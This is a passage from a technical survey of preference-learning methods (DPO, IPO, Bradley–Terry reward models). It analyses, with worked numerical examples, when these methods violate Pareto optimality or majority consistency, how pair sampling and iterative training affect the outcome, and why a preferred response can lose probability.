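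A more expressive score removes the problem up to a point, but polynomials of a fixed degree can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample needs only two features, x and y, and three voters. Two voters care only about x and one only about y. Hollender and Kraiczy place responses along several lines so that −x − y is the only polynomial of the allowed degree that reaches the lowest possible loss. One further response sits at (δ, δ), next to another at (0, 0). Every voter prefers the response at (δ, δ) because it has more of both features, but −x − y gives it the lower score.

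The construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree could give those 112 responses any scores, and then PO would hold. So the theorem means that for every degree, some set of responses is too large for polynomials of that degree.

Hollender and Kraiczy's result for neural networks with one hidden layer of d units has the same form. For every width, PO can fail under some limit on the weights. The proof uses 27 responses for two hidden units and 1,683 for ten, although a network with ten units has only 41 adjustable numbers. They conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

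They also look for data that would make linear scores safe. This depends on the direction and length of x_i − x_j, the difference between the features of two compared responses. Equal coverage of pairs is not enough, since the four-response example already has it. They guarantee PO when the differences are evenly spread and of equal length, and at least two voters have different directions.

Under such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and on how closely θ points along that voter's direction. Suppose all voters like some direction but θ gives it a negative score. Tilting θ toward that direction, without changing its length, would align θ more closely with every voter and lower every voter's loss, so θ cannot be the best fit. The best fit therefore never reverses a unanimous preference, even on pairs that don't appear in the data, which matters for a model that has to score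 new responses.

Dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss makes all the differences equally long. For the four responses, the comparison between c' and c then counts as much as any other, and the best weights become about (−0.19, 1.87), which put c' above c. This removes the PO failure but creates a majority failure. The weight on the first feature is now negative, so b scores higher than a, although two of the three voters prefer a.

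Something similar happens in the ideal setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable there. If a share p of voters has one direction and the rest have another, PMC requires the weights to jump from the second direction to the first as p passes one half. An average of the two directions may serve voters better. Evenly spread comparison directions do not guarantee PO when their lengths differ, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with lengths that follow an ellipse.

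### Errors that more capacity removes and errors that it cannot

A larger model affects the two kinds of axiom failure differently. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) offer a way to separate them. They study scores of the form r = g(φ), where the embedding φ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a response and g turns that list into a score. They prove that the excess loss of such a score, compared with a predictor that treats each pair separately, is exactly the sum of two parts.

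The first part, the embedding loss, arises because the model has to predict an average preference for responses that the embedding does not distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, is the distance between these averaged preferences and what the scores predict. Some agreement cost remains even with a perfect embedding if no set of scores fits people's preferences.

In their example, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each by two to one. A one-bit embedding gives y1 and y3 the same representation, so the model must score them equally. A second bit separates all three responses, but scores still cannot represent this cycle.

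The remaining error comes from what Wills and colleagues call the triangle-curl, the average squared sum of the log-odds around a triple of responses. Their upper bound on the error left with a large enough network is 1/24 of the triangle-curl. For scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the data, Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least 1/18 of a weighted version of the same average, which gives less weight to triples with more lopsided preferences.

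For the circle of three responses, sampled equally, the upper bound is 0.040 and the lower bound is 0.012. The minimum for an unrestricted model is 0.038, close to the upper bound, and adding capacity cannot lower it.

The four-response example contains both sorts of error. Summed over the six pairs, the excess loss is about 0.72 for the linear fit and about 0.45 with unrestricted scores, so extra capacity removes a little over a third of it. Extra capacity also removes the Pareto failure. The remaining loss comes from the triangle-curl, and it leaves a weakness on the majority side, since b and c' tie in the unrestricted fit although two of the three voters prefer b.

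The embedding loss alone does not predict PO failures. All four responses in the example have different features, so the embedding loss is zero and the entire 0.72 is agreement cost. The linear fit lacks a flexible enough g. If the embedding distinguishes every response and g can give each one any score, the model is effectively unrestricted.

Dong and colleagues go further and conclude that a richer embedding can make the total worse. They fitted explicit rewards and DPO's implicit reward to synthetic preferences and to real ones, including ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. For both methods, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. One would expect the two parts to move in opposite directions, since a finer embedding makes more disagreements visible.

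But if g is unrestricted, a finer embedding that keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because every score available before is still available. In their three-response example, the one-bit and two-bit embeddings have the same lowest loss. The increase in their experiments must come from something else, such as incomplete fitting or finer embeddings that lose some of the coarser ones' distinctions, so it is weak evidence against larger models.

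They also examine training in rounds. In each round, the model learns a new embedding and score, then samples more heavily from responses that score well. This procedure doesn't guarantee that either part of the error shrinks. Training can settle only where all the responses the model still samples have the same score. This result depends on the mix of responses changing between rounds, so we can infer little from it about DPO on a fixed dataset.

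### Evidence from real preferences

How often do shared features reverse unanimous preferences outside constructed examples? Nasipuri and colleagues give the most direct measurement. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people who are debating a question. In each of 2,710 cases, five people ranked four such statements. The researchers sampled 500 cases at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 numbers from a frozen text-embedding model, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. They then counted the pairs that the reward ranked against the voters:

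| method | unanimous pairs reversed | other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| linear reward fitted to the axioms | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second row comes from the paper's own method. It gives each response its own correction, called slack, and requires the corrected scores to respect every unanimous pair and as many majority pairs as possible without creating a cycle. It keeps the corrections small and adds a penalty for each pair on which the linear part doesn't meet these requirements on its own. The corrections can't be used for new responses, so the table counts only the linear part's errors.

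Unrestricted scores would have given zero rather than 2.24 percent, because all five people ranked all four statements in each case. Every pair within a case therefore had equal coverage, and the earlier proof applies to each case separately. The reversals must come from sharing 768 weights across 500 cases, or from an optimizer that stopped early. The lower row shows that the linear class was not the main obstacle. Some linear reward agreed with nearly all unanimous pairs, but minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss did not produce it.

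The majority column is harder to interpret because unrestricted Bradley–Terry scores also reverse some majorities, as they do for the five voters. The 22.71 percent therefore includes both failures caused by the features and failures caused by the loss, and Nasipuri and colleagues do not report how many majorities unrestricted scores would reverse here.

They also state exactly when no linear score can satisfy a set of preferences. Each preference gives a difference, the winner's features minus the loser's. The preferences conflict exactly when some of these differences, multiplied by positive weights, sum to zero. In the earlier example with three lengths, preferring 200 words to both 100 and 300 gives differences of +100 and −100, which sum to zero.

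When the features are in general position, meaning that no unnecessary coincidences occur among them, d features can therefore express every ranking and every set of scores for up to d + 1 responses, so the model is unrestricted for those responses. The limit is slightly different for separate prompts, because only differences within a prompt matter. Four statements per case give three independent differences, so 768 features could cover at most 256 cases, about half of the 500 in each sample.

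### Do large language models count as unrestricted?

A language model has billions of parameters, and a preference dataset usually has between thousands and a few million comparisons, so the model can plausibly fit almost any scores on its training pairs. The constructions above would then not apply to those pairs, since each uses more responses than the model has parameters.

This is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, developers do not train to that point. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the loss on held-out data is lowest while most of the reference model's wrong rankings remain. A model whose training stops there has not used its capacity to treat every response separately. Its implicit reward reflects the changes that were easiest to make through the shared parameters, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences probably have the most influence, as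 in Hollender and Kraiczy's budget.

The second reason is that people use the model on prompts that are not in the data, where only shared parameters can guide it. The PO proof for unrestricted policies does not cover those prompts, however many parameters the model has. Hollender and Kraiczy make the same point about reward models when they extend PO from the compared responses to every direction in the feature space.

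Published experiments show that sharing matters, but not that it causes Pareto failures. When Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, DPO's implicit reward was far from an ordinary reward model's scores. They did not count reversals of unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues counted them, but only for a linear score on a frozen embedding. Dong and colleagues compared DPO with explicit rewards on small embeddings of jokes and sushi, not in a full language model.

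A larger model can separate c from c' where a smaller one cannot, which helps PO. But when each pair has only one label, the larger model can also memorize labels that depend on which annotator happened to see the pair, and a single label can reverse a unanimous preference by chance. No one has measured how large either effect is for DPO on a language model.

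## Whether all pairs of responses are compared equally often

DPO with an unrestricted policy satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) if each comparison consists of two independent draws from the same distribution. Common responses are then compared more often than rare ones, but how often two responses are compared depends only on how common each one is. Developers often pair responses in other ways, such as comparing a new model's response with an old model's. Some pairs are then compared much less often than they would be under independent draws, and DPO can reverse a preference that every voter shares, even with an unrestricted policy.

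### A chain of comparisons that reverses a unanimous preference

Three equally large groups of voters rank four responses:

| group | ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, W, Z |
| 2 | X, W, Z, Y |
| 3 | W, Z, Y, X |

Everyone prefers W to Z. Suppose developers compare only three pairs: X with W, Y with X, and Z with Y. Two of the three groups prefer X to W, two prefer Y to X, and two prefer Z to Y. (This example, its variants and their numbers come from direct calculation and not from the papers.)

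These pairs form a chain with no loop, so Bradley–Terry scores can match all three shares exactly. X leads W by log 2, Y leads X by log 2 and Z leads Y by log 2, so Z leads W by 3·log 2 ≈ 2.08. DPO's implicit reward has the same gap, because the change of variables holds however often each pair appears. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the policy produces Z 53 percent of the time and W 7 percent. At β = 0.1, Z is about a billion times as likely as W.

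If the developers had compared all six pairs equally often, W would have had the highest win rate, followed by X, Y and Z. The chain gives the opposite ranking. The developers can't detect this from the loss, because the fit is perfect on every pair in the data. Collecting more labels for the same three pairs would not reveal the problem either.

One might object that no method could do better, because nobody asked the voters about W and Z. The same three shares could come from a population in which eight people in nine prefer Z to W. But the failure persists when the data do contain the unanimous preference. Suppose there are N comparisons for each pair in the chain and n direct comparisons of W and Z, all won by W. At the minimum the three gaps along the chain are equal. Call each of them d, so that Z leads W by 3d. The loss is then

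L(d) = −3N·[ (2/3)·log σ(d) + (1/3)·log σ(−d) ] − n·log σ(−3d)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

N·(2/3 − σ(d)) = n·σ(3d)

The left side falls as d rises and the right side grows, so there is one solution. At d = 0 the left side is N/6 and the right side is n/2. The solution is therefore positive, with Z above W, exactly when n < N/3. For N = 100:

| direct comparisons of W and Z | Z's lead over W |
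|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 33 | 0.01 |
| 34 | −0.02 |
| 100 | −1.07 |

W can win all 33 direct comparisons with Z and still get the lower score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one set of scores explains every pair, so the 300 comparisons along the chain also count as evidence about W and Z, and they outweigh the direct comparisons.

The threshold depends on how lopsided the comparisons in the chain are. If a share q of voters prefers each response to the one before it, the reversal lasts while n < N(2q − 1), however long the chain. A voter who prefers W to Z must disagree with at least one step from W up to Z, so in a chain of k steps q can be at most (k − 1)/k. With two steps that is one half, which is too little to put Z ahead, so the failure needs at least four responses. In longer chains, the reversal can be larger and take more direct comparisons to remove.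 With ten steps and q = 0.9, Z leads W by about 22 if nobody compares them directly, and removing the reversal takes 80 direct comparisons for every 100 on each step.

The earlier proof of PO breaks down at one point. Let w_ij be the number of times i meets j. The condition for the minimum is

Σ_j w_ij P_ij = Σ_j w_ij σ(r_i − r_j)

When the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, w_ij is proportional to μ_i·μ_j, so μ_i cancels and both sides average over the same opponents for every response. In the chain, W is compared only with X, and Z only with Y, so the win rates of W and Z are not comparable. Noothigattu and colleagues guarantee Pareto optimality under a condition that requires, among other things, that X beat W fewer times than it beats Z. The chain doesn't contradict their theorem, because X beats W about 67 times and is never compared with Z.

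### Comparing the responses of two models

The same failure can occur even if no one deliberately leaves out a pair. Suppose one model produces only W and Y, another produces only X and Z, and each comparison takes one independent draw from each model. If Y is ten times as common as W, and X is ten times as common as Z, then on average, out of every 121 comparisons, 100 are between Y and X, 10 between X and W, 10 between Z and Y, and 1 between W and Z. For the same three groups of voters, Z's score is 1.36 above W's. The reversal begins once each model produces its more common response about 2.4 times as often as its rarer one. Independent draws therefore protect PO only if both responses come from the same distribution.

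Few datasets are documented well enough to check them against this condition, but developers describe choosing pairs in a wide range of ways. Rafailov and colleagues' procedure meets the condition because it draws both responses from the reference model. Asking each annotator to rank all the responses to a prompt also meets it, since every pair then appears equally often. HelpSteer contains only scores for single responses, so whoever turns them into pairs decides how often each pair appears.

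Other methods choose pairs for a purpose. Chen, He and colleagues cite samplers that concentrate comparisons on more informative responses, aim for better coverage or quality, or make training converge faster. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), on models that process images as well as text, describes a curriculum whose later stages deliberately use preferred responses that the original reference model would almost never produce. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a variant of DPO and rebuilds its preference pairs before every round of training. In one extra round, the model classifies sampled responses by whether the speaker is an assistant or a stakeholder in the user's situation. Each pair in that round contains one response from each class, with the assistant's labeled as preferred,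 so the round provides no comparisons within either class.

There are good practical reasons for these designs, and using one does not show that a PO failure has occurred. To find a failure, a developer would need to know how often each kind of response is compared with each other kind, which is harder to find out than the procedure itself. The relevant counts also span prompts, because a language model treats similar responses to different prompts alike.

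Unbalanced pairs matter much less if people's preferences really follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any set of comparisons that connects all the responses then leads to the same scores, given enough data, but the choice of pairs still affects precision. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that whether the estimated scores approach the true ones depends critically on which pairs are compared, and that known guarantees can be restrictive for unbalanced designs. It cites work that treats the comparisons as an electrical network, in which the error in the gap between two responses behaves like the resistance between two points. Variances along a chain add up like resistors in series, so with 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of Z's lead over W would be about 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a single step.

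### What the choice of sampling distribution can repair

When both responses come from the same distribution μ, PO holds, and the remaining question is how far a good choice of μ can prevent majority failures. Chen, He and colleagues answer this for IPO, a method related to DPO that uses a squared loss. Both methods rank responses by the weighted win rate W_i, so any theorem about the order of IPO's implicit reward also applies to DPO's.

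The ranking that DPO and IPO share depends on drawing both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. When some pairs are compared more often than others, the two methods can disagree. Suppose 90 percent of voters prefer A to B, 72 percent prefer C to B, 72 percent prefer D to C, and developers compare only those pairs, equally often. DPO adds log-odds and puts A above D by 0.31, while IPO adds margins and puts D above A. IPO is no safer than DPO in the chain example, where it also ranks Z above W whenever n < N/3.

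Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed μ makes IPO put the Condorcet winner (the response that beats every other by majority) first for every preference matrix. For each μ, they construct a counterexample with three responses. The winner beats both rivals by a margin proportional to how often μ samples the third response, and the second response beats the third by a much larger margin. With equal sampling, the winner beats each rival 58 percent of the time and the second response beats the third 92 percent of the time, which is close to the pattern of the five voters.

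If μ can depend on the voters, however, some μ always puts the winner first. It is enough for nearly all the samples to be the winner itself, because its win rate is then about one half, while every rival's is about its share against the winner, which is below one half. If the winner beats every rival with a share of at least 1/2 + ε, sampling it more than 1 − 2ε of the time always suffices, by a short calculation that is not in the paper. That means more than 80 percent of the time for majorities of 60 percent, and more than 98 percent for majorities of 51 percent. For the five voters, it is enough that C makes up less than 20 percent of the samples.

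The theorem also covers cases without a single winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that all beat everything outside the group. There is a mix of its members against which each member wins at least half the time. Every response outside the group loses to all the members, so it wins less than half the time against the mix. Sampling almost entirely from this mix therefore ranks the whole group above the rest.

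The difficulty is that one has to know the majorities before choosing the samples. Chen, He and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work. Concentrated sampling is also wasteful, because if 98 percent of draws are the winner, about 96 percent of the pairs contain the winner twice and provide no information.

For the full majority order, even perfect knowledge may not help. Chen, He and colleagues prove that some majority rankings cannot be recovered by any μ that gives every response some probability. The following vote counts among sixteen voters, which differ from the matrix in their proof, show why. The majority order is D, E, F, G, and complete rankings can produce these counts:

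| votes for | against E | against F | against G |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| E | – | 15 | 13 |
| F | – | – | 10 |

Working out the win rates gives

W_D − W_E = (μ_D + μ_E)/8 − (μ_F + μ_G)/4

W_F − W_G = (μ_F + μ_G)/8 − (μ_D + μ_E)/8

E does better than D against the two weaker responses, F and G, so D ranks above E only if D and E make up at least two thirds of the samples. G does better than F against the two stronger responses, D and E, so F ranks above G only if D and E make up at most half of the samples. Both pairs therefore can't be ranked correctly at once.

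The same paper also constructs preferences under which the Condorcet winner can land in any position except the last, depending on the sampling distribution μ. It can never be last because its weighted win rate is above one half, and the average win rate over all samples is exactly one half.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is the same for every μ if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. If the preferences follow such a model, its true scores predict every pair exactly and therefore minimize the loss for every μ. For the converse, suppose one solution works for every μ, and consider a μ under which almost all the samples are i or j in equal parts. The solution must then predict P_ij exactly. The same argument applies to every other pair, so the preferences must follow a Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, DPO's result depends on how developers sampled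 the responses, even with unlimited data. If preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that margins never shrink with distance along the majority ranking, the sampling can change the sizes of the gaps between scores but not the order of the responses.

This result limits another of their findings, that IPO can separate the best responses more sharply when the samples lean towards them. Their main example uses Bradley–Terry preferences. Suppose two good responses have true scores of 1 and 0 and eight poor ones have scores of −3. IPO's gap between the good ones is 0.07 when all ten are equally common and 0.21 when the good ones make up 90 percent of the samples. DPO's gap is 1 in both cases. They also derive a related effect for DPO, in which more uniform sampling reduces a weighted average of the gaps, but it can occur only when preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

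### When the policy supplies its own comparisons

When developers train in rounds, the latest policy can supply both the responses for the next comparisons and the next reference model. Chen, He and colleagues describe such procedures with two numbers, λ and τ. A share λ of the samples comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The number τ sets the next reference model, which is proportional to π_t^τ·π_ref^(1−τ), where π_t is the current policy and π_ref the original reference model. At τ = 0 the reference model never changes, and at τ = 1 it is always the latest policy.

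Sampling from the policy can repair a majority failure. Train on the five voters with a uniform reference model, β = 1, λ = 1 and τ = 0. The first round starts from equal sampling and, as calculated earlier, favors B but produces C only 11 percent of the time. C now makes up less than 20 percent of the samples, so in the second round A overtakes B, and the policy produces A 50 percent of the time, B 41 percent and C 9 percent. At β = 0.1 the change is more dramatic, from 95 percent B to 98 percent A. Repeated training on a fixed set of comparisons does the opposite and moves the policy towards B. (These figures are also direct calculations.)

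This correction isn't reliable. For example, three responses might beat each other in a circle, each winning 90 percent of comparisons with the next, while a fourth, the Condorcet winner, beats each of them in 51 percent. If β is small and the policy mostly produces one response in the circle, the next round favors the response that beats it 90 percent of the time. The policy then keeps cycling through the three and never settles on the Condorcet winner.

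For a circle of three responses without a fourth, Chen, He and colleagues give an exact condition. Suppose each response beats the next with a share 1/2 + m, and the reference model and the fixed source are uniform. A policy that gives all three the same probability reproduces itself, but after any small disturbance DPO moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

τ² + (16/3)·(mλ/β)² > 1

For IPO, 1/3 replaces 16/3. With two-to-one majorities, τ = 0 and λ = 1, DPO is unstable when β is below about 0.38, and IPO when β is below about 0.10. At β = 0.1, DPO stays at the equal mixture only if less than about 26 percent of the samples come from the current policy. If the reference model is always the latest policy, no β is large enough for stability. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires nothing when majorities form a cycle, so the oscillation violates neither axiom. But because of the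 oscillation, the response users see most often depends on when the developer stops training.

Strongly transitive preferences lead to collapse instead. Each round adds the learned gap, divided by β, to the log-odds and carries over a share τ of what earlier rounds added. If the comparisons stay the same, these additions form a geometric series, and the log-odds settle at the original reference model's log-odds plus

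(r_i − r_j) / (β(1 − τ))

With τ = 0.9, repeated training therefore gives the same result as a single round at one tenth of β. At τ = 1 the sum grows without limit, and the policy eventually produces only the top response. Chen, He and colleagues prove similar results when the samples change too, if the preferences are strongly transitive and no two neighboring responses are equivalent. The ranking remains correct throughout, so PMC holds even as the probabilities of the other responses fall to nearly zero.

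They also prove that training converges to a single policy, for any preferences, if τ and λ/β are small enough. This guarantee is nearly tight for IPO. In the circle with two-to-one majorities, with τ = 0 and λ = 0.1, IPO is guaranteed to converge when β is above 0.014 and oscillates when β is below 0.010. DPO oscillates when β is below about 0.04, but its guarantee requires β to be at least 4.4, far above the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1. Most practical settings lie between these two results.

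The paper's simulations fill part of the gap by running the update rules on the preference matrices built from HelpSteer. With cyclic preferences, DPO's oscillations grew as β fell or λ rose but hardly changed with τ. With strongly transitive preferences, lowering β was the main cause of collapse, and raising λ made the final policy slightly more varied. That last result conflicts with the paper's warning that sampling more from the policy drives it towards collapse. The simulations use only four responses per prompt and don't train a language model.

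An experiment with a real language model supports the prediction about the reference model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) applied DPO repeatedly to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using preference pairs meant to bring out a trait such as misanthropy. Each cycle used its starting model as the reference model. The trait could grow stronger from cycle to cycle when each cycle started from the previous cycle's model, but not when each started from the initial model. These set-ups correspond roughly to τ = 1 and τ = 0, though the experiment concerned a single trait and not voters who disagree.

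*TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that mistakes accumulate in the same way. If noisy preferences distort the policy in one round and that policy becomes the next reference model, the distortion enters the next objective and may grow. Performance can also oscillate.

The obvious remedy, keeping the original reference model, causes a problem when later comparisons involve responses that this model would almost never produce. As *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* points out, even a small increase in such a response's probability is huge relative to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward then becomes very large, the loss on that pair falls almost to zero, and training on it nearly stops while the policy still rarely produces the preferred response. The paper's method avoids this by updating the reference model at each stage,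 which adds each stage's reward to those before it.

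## What happens when the preferences in the data are deterministic

In most of the examples so far, voters disagreed often enough to keep the fitted scores finite. Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair, so one response simply wins. DPO's loss may then have no minimum. The longer training runs, the further the policy moves from the reference model, and β doesn't set a point where it stops. (The worked numbers in this section come from direct calculation unless the text names a source for them.)

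### One pair with a certain winner

Suppose the data contain a single pair and i always beats j. Write m for the gap in implicit reward, h_i − h_j. The DPO loss is

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

This is positive for every finite m and approaches zero only as m grows without limit. By the definition of the implicit reward,

m = β·[ log(π(i)/π(j)) − log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)) ]

When i is always preferred to j, minimizing the DPO loss makes log(π(i)/π(j)) grow without limit, because the reference term and β are fixed. If i and j are the only possible responses, the policy ends up always producing i, however large β is and however strongly the reference model favors j.

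Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to motivate their method, identity preference optimization (IPO). They note that the example applies even when the population is divided, as long as the sampled labels are unanimous. If 80 percent of people prefer i, three random labels all agree 52 percent of the time. With only one label, the sample is always unanimous.

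"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also describes an experiment in which small policies were trained on three responses. Each pair of responses had one label, and together the labels formed a ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to always producing the top-ranked response at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference model when β was large.

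RLHF has the same problem in theory, since the best reward for a response that always wins is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards far from infinite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

Nearly deterministic preferences have almost the same effect when β is small. If one voter in a hundred prefers j, m stops growing at log 99 ≈ 4.6. With a uniform reference model, the policy then produces i 99 percent of the time at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the odds of i over j are about 10^20 to 1.

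### When finite scores exist

With more than two responses, the scores can be finite even if one response always beats another. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, a response from each group wins at least one comparison against a response from the other. This is equivalent to Noothigattu and colleagues' condition that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

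If one group of responses never loses to the other, raising all of its scores by the same amount improves every prediction between the groups and changes none within them, so the training loss keeps falling as those scores rise. If each group sometimes beats the other, moving their scores far apart makes the training loss very large on the comparisons that the lower-scored group won, which keeps the scores finite.

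The five voters meet the condition, although all of them prefer B to C. There are three ways to split the responses:

| split | a win for the single response | a win for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | A beats B (3 voters) | B beats A (2 voters) |
| B against A and C | B beats C (5 voters) | A beats B (3 voters) |
| C against A and B | C beats A (2 voters) | B beats C (5 voters) |

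The comparisons with A limit B's lead over C to 1.546. A larger lead would require lowering C's score, which conflicts with the two votes for C over A, or raising B's score, which conflicts with the three votes for A over B. Without A in the data, the gap between B and C would be infinite. Wills and colleagues prove that a predictor with a separate value for each pair has an infinite optimum wherever a preference is certain, and their triangle-curl results exclude such preferences. Because DPO gives each response a single score, its predicted gap can stay finite where a more flexible model would predict the preference with certainty.

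If the two minority voters rank the responses B, A, C instead of B, C, A, then C never wins and its score falls without limit. The gap between A and B is still log 1.5. At β = 1 with a uniform reference model, the policy approaches 60 percent A, 40 percent B and no C. The temperature and the reference model still determine how A and B share the probability, but they can no longer keep C's probability above zero.

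### Single labels and majority relabeling

Xiao, Shi and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry scores agree with the majority when each pair has one label, or when developers relabel each pair by majority vote. In both cases, the share of labels favoring each response in a pair is either 0 or 1, and such data can make the scores infinite.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) applies only when the majorities form a ranking. If every pair has a single label and the labels form a ranking, the top response never loses, so its score is infinite. Single labels therefore never give finite scores when PMC applies to them. The same is true of Condorcet consistency, which applies only when one response beats every other and so has no losses. For the five voters, with one randomly chosen labeler per pair, the labels form a ranking 76 percent of the time. In the other 24 percent, the labels form a cycle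 and the scores are finite.

Majority relabeling has the same effect. For the five voters, A then beats B and C with certainty, and the policy approaches 100 percent A at every β. This corrects the majority order, but it gives all of the probability to an option that has only a 60 percent majority.

This policy satisfies every axiom when judged against the labels. The reference model can no longer reverse a unanimous preference, because the β thresholds for the policy's probabilities apply only when the gap is finite. But the labels may not reflect people's preferences. If 80 percent of people prefer i and the pair has one label, there is a one in five chance that the policy learns to produce j every time. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) notes that methods like DPO assume deterministic labels even though the annotators behind popular datasets disagree. A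 label from an evenly divided population has the same effect on the policy as one from a unanimous population.

Whether the scores diverge in practice depends on how much the model generalizes. If it memorizes the labels for each prompt, its scores diverge wherever the labels form a ranking. If it shares scores across many prompts that bring up the five voters' disagreement, it has to fit both wins and losses, so its scores stay finite but it repeats the majority failure.

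### What the temperature does in finite training

Training runs stop before the scores become infinite, and β then affects how far the policy has moved. A loss of 0.01 on a pair requires m ≈ 4.6. Because m is β times the change in log-odds, the log-odds must move by 4.6 at β = 1, 46 at β = 0.1 (which multiplies the odds by about 10^20) and 460 at β = 0.01.

A smaller β also makes each step smaller at first. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter (a logit) for each response. If δ is the change in log-odds and t is the learning rate times the number of steps, plain gradient descent with small steps gives

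dδ/dt = 2β·σ(−βδ)

Solving this for different amounts of training gives the following changes in log-odds:

| t | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.2 | 46 | 44 |
| 500,000 | 13.8 | 92 | 457 |

The change keeps growing in every column. A small β holds the policy near the reference model in short runs but lets it move much further in long runs. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) also conclude, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, that β can slow the approach to the degenerate policy but cannot change the end point. The table assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used, rescales small gradients and can therefore move the policy faster.

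### Where the probability goes

With more than two possible responses, the loser's probability can go to zero without the winner's going to one. Fisch and colleagues consider pairs that have no responses in common, with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the loss approaches its lowest value whenever the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero and every winning response keeps some probability. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. The assumptions are strong, but Fisch and colleagues argue that real training is close to them, because datasets have few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are labels.

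The winner can also contribute little to a large margin. Suppose the reference model produces it 10 percent of the time. Its probability can grow at most tenfold, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds of the winner over the loser. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires those log-odds to rise by 46, so at least 43.7 must come from making the loser less likely, by a factor of about 10^19. *Rethinking DPO* similarly argues that the logarithm gives the loser a disproportionate effect on the loss. The limit matters less for long texts, because their probabilities start out so small that they can grow enormously.

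Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a different explanation. DPO's loss comes from an objective with a penalty summed over all possible responses. They prove that an objective whose penalty covers only the compared responses leads to exactly the same loss. For each response in the data, that penalty is

β·π_ref(y)·t·log t, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y)

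The function t·log t is lowest at t = 1/e, not at t = 1. The restricted penalty therefore falls when every compared response drops to about 37 percent of its reference probability, and the remaining probability can move to other texts without adding to the penalty. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some text outside the data has at least as high a reward as the compared responses, every optimum of the restricted objective has t ≤ 1/e for all of those responses. This shows that the loss is the same for both objectives, though not that DPO training will find such a policy.

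### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Several groups have observed that the preferred response often loses probability during DPO training, even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign when the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and as catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

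To rule out complicated causes, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt, which contained a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| model | trained preference | probability of the preferred word | opposing words that gained |
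|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |

In the last row, the probability moved to variants such as "yes", so the drop was benign. The opposing words gained probability when the two compared words had similar meanings.

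Razin and colleagues trace this to how language models compute probabilities. The model represents the prompt as a vector h and each word z as a vector W_z, and gives z a probability proportional to exp(⟨W_z, h⟩). To favor "No" over "Never", training moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. If the two vectors are similar, their shared part cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with some third word's vector than with W_No.

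For example, let the vectors be (−1, 0) for "No", (−1, −0.5) for "Never" and (0.5, 1) for "Yes", and let h start at (−4, 0). "No" and "Never" then each have a probability of nearly one half, and "Yes" has about 0.1 percent. Training changes h only by increasing its second coordinate. When that coordinate reaches 10, the odds of "No" over "Never" have risen to 148 to 1, but "Yes" has 98 percent of the probability and "No" has about 2 percent.

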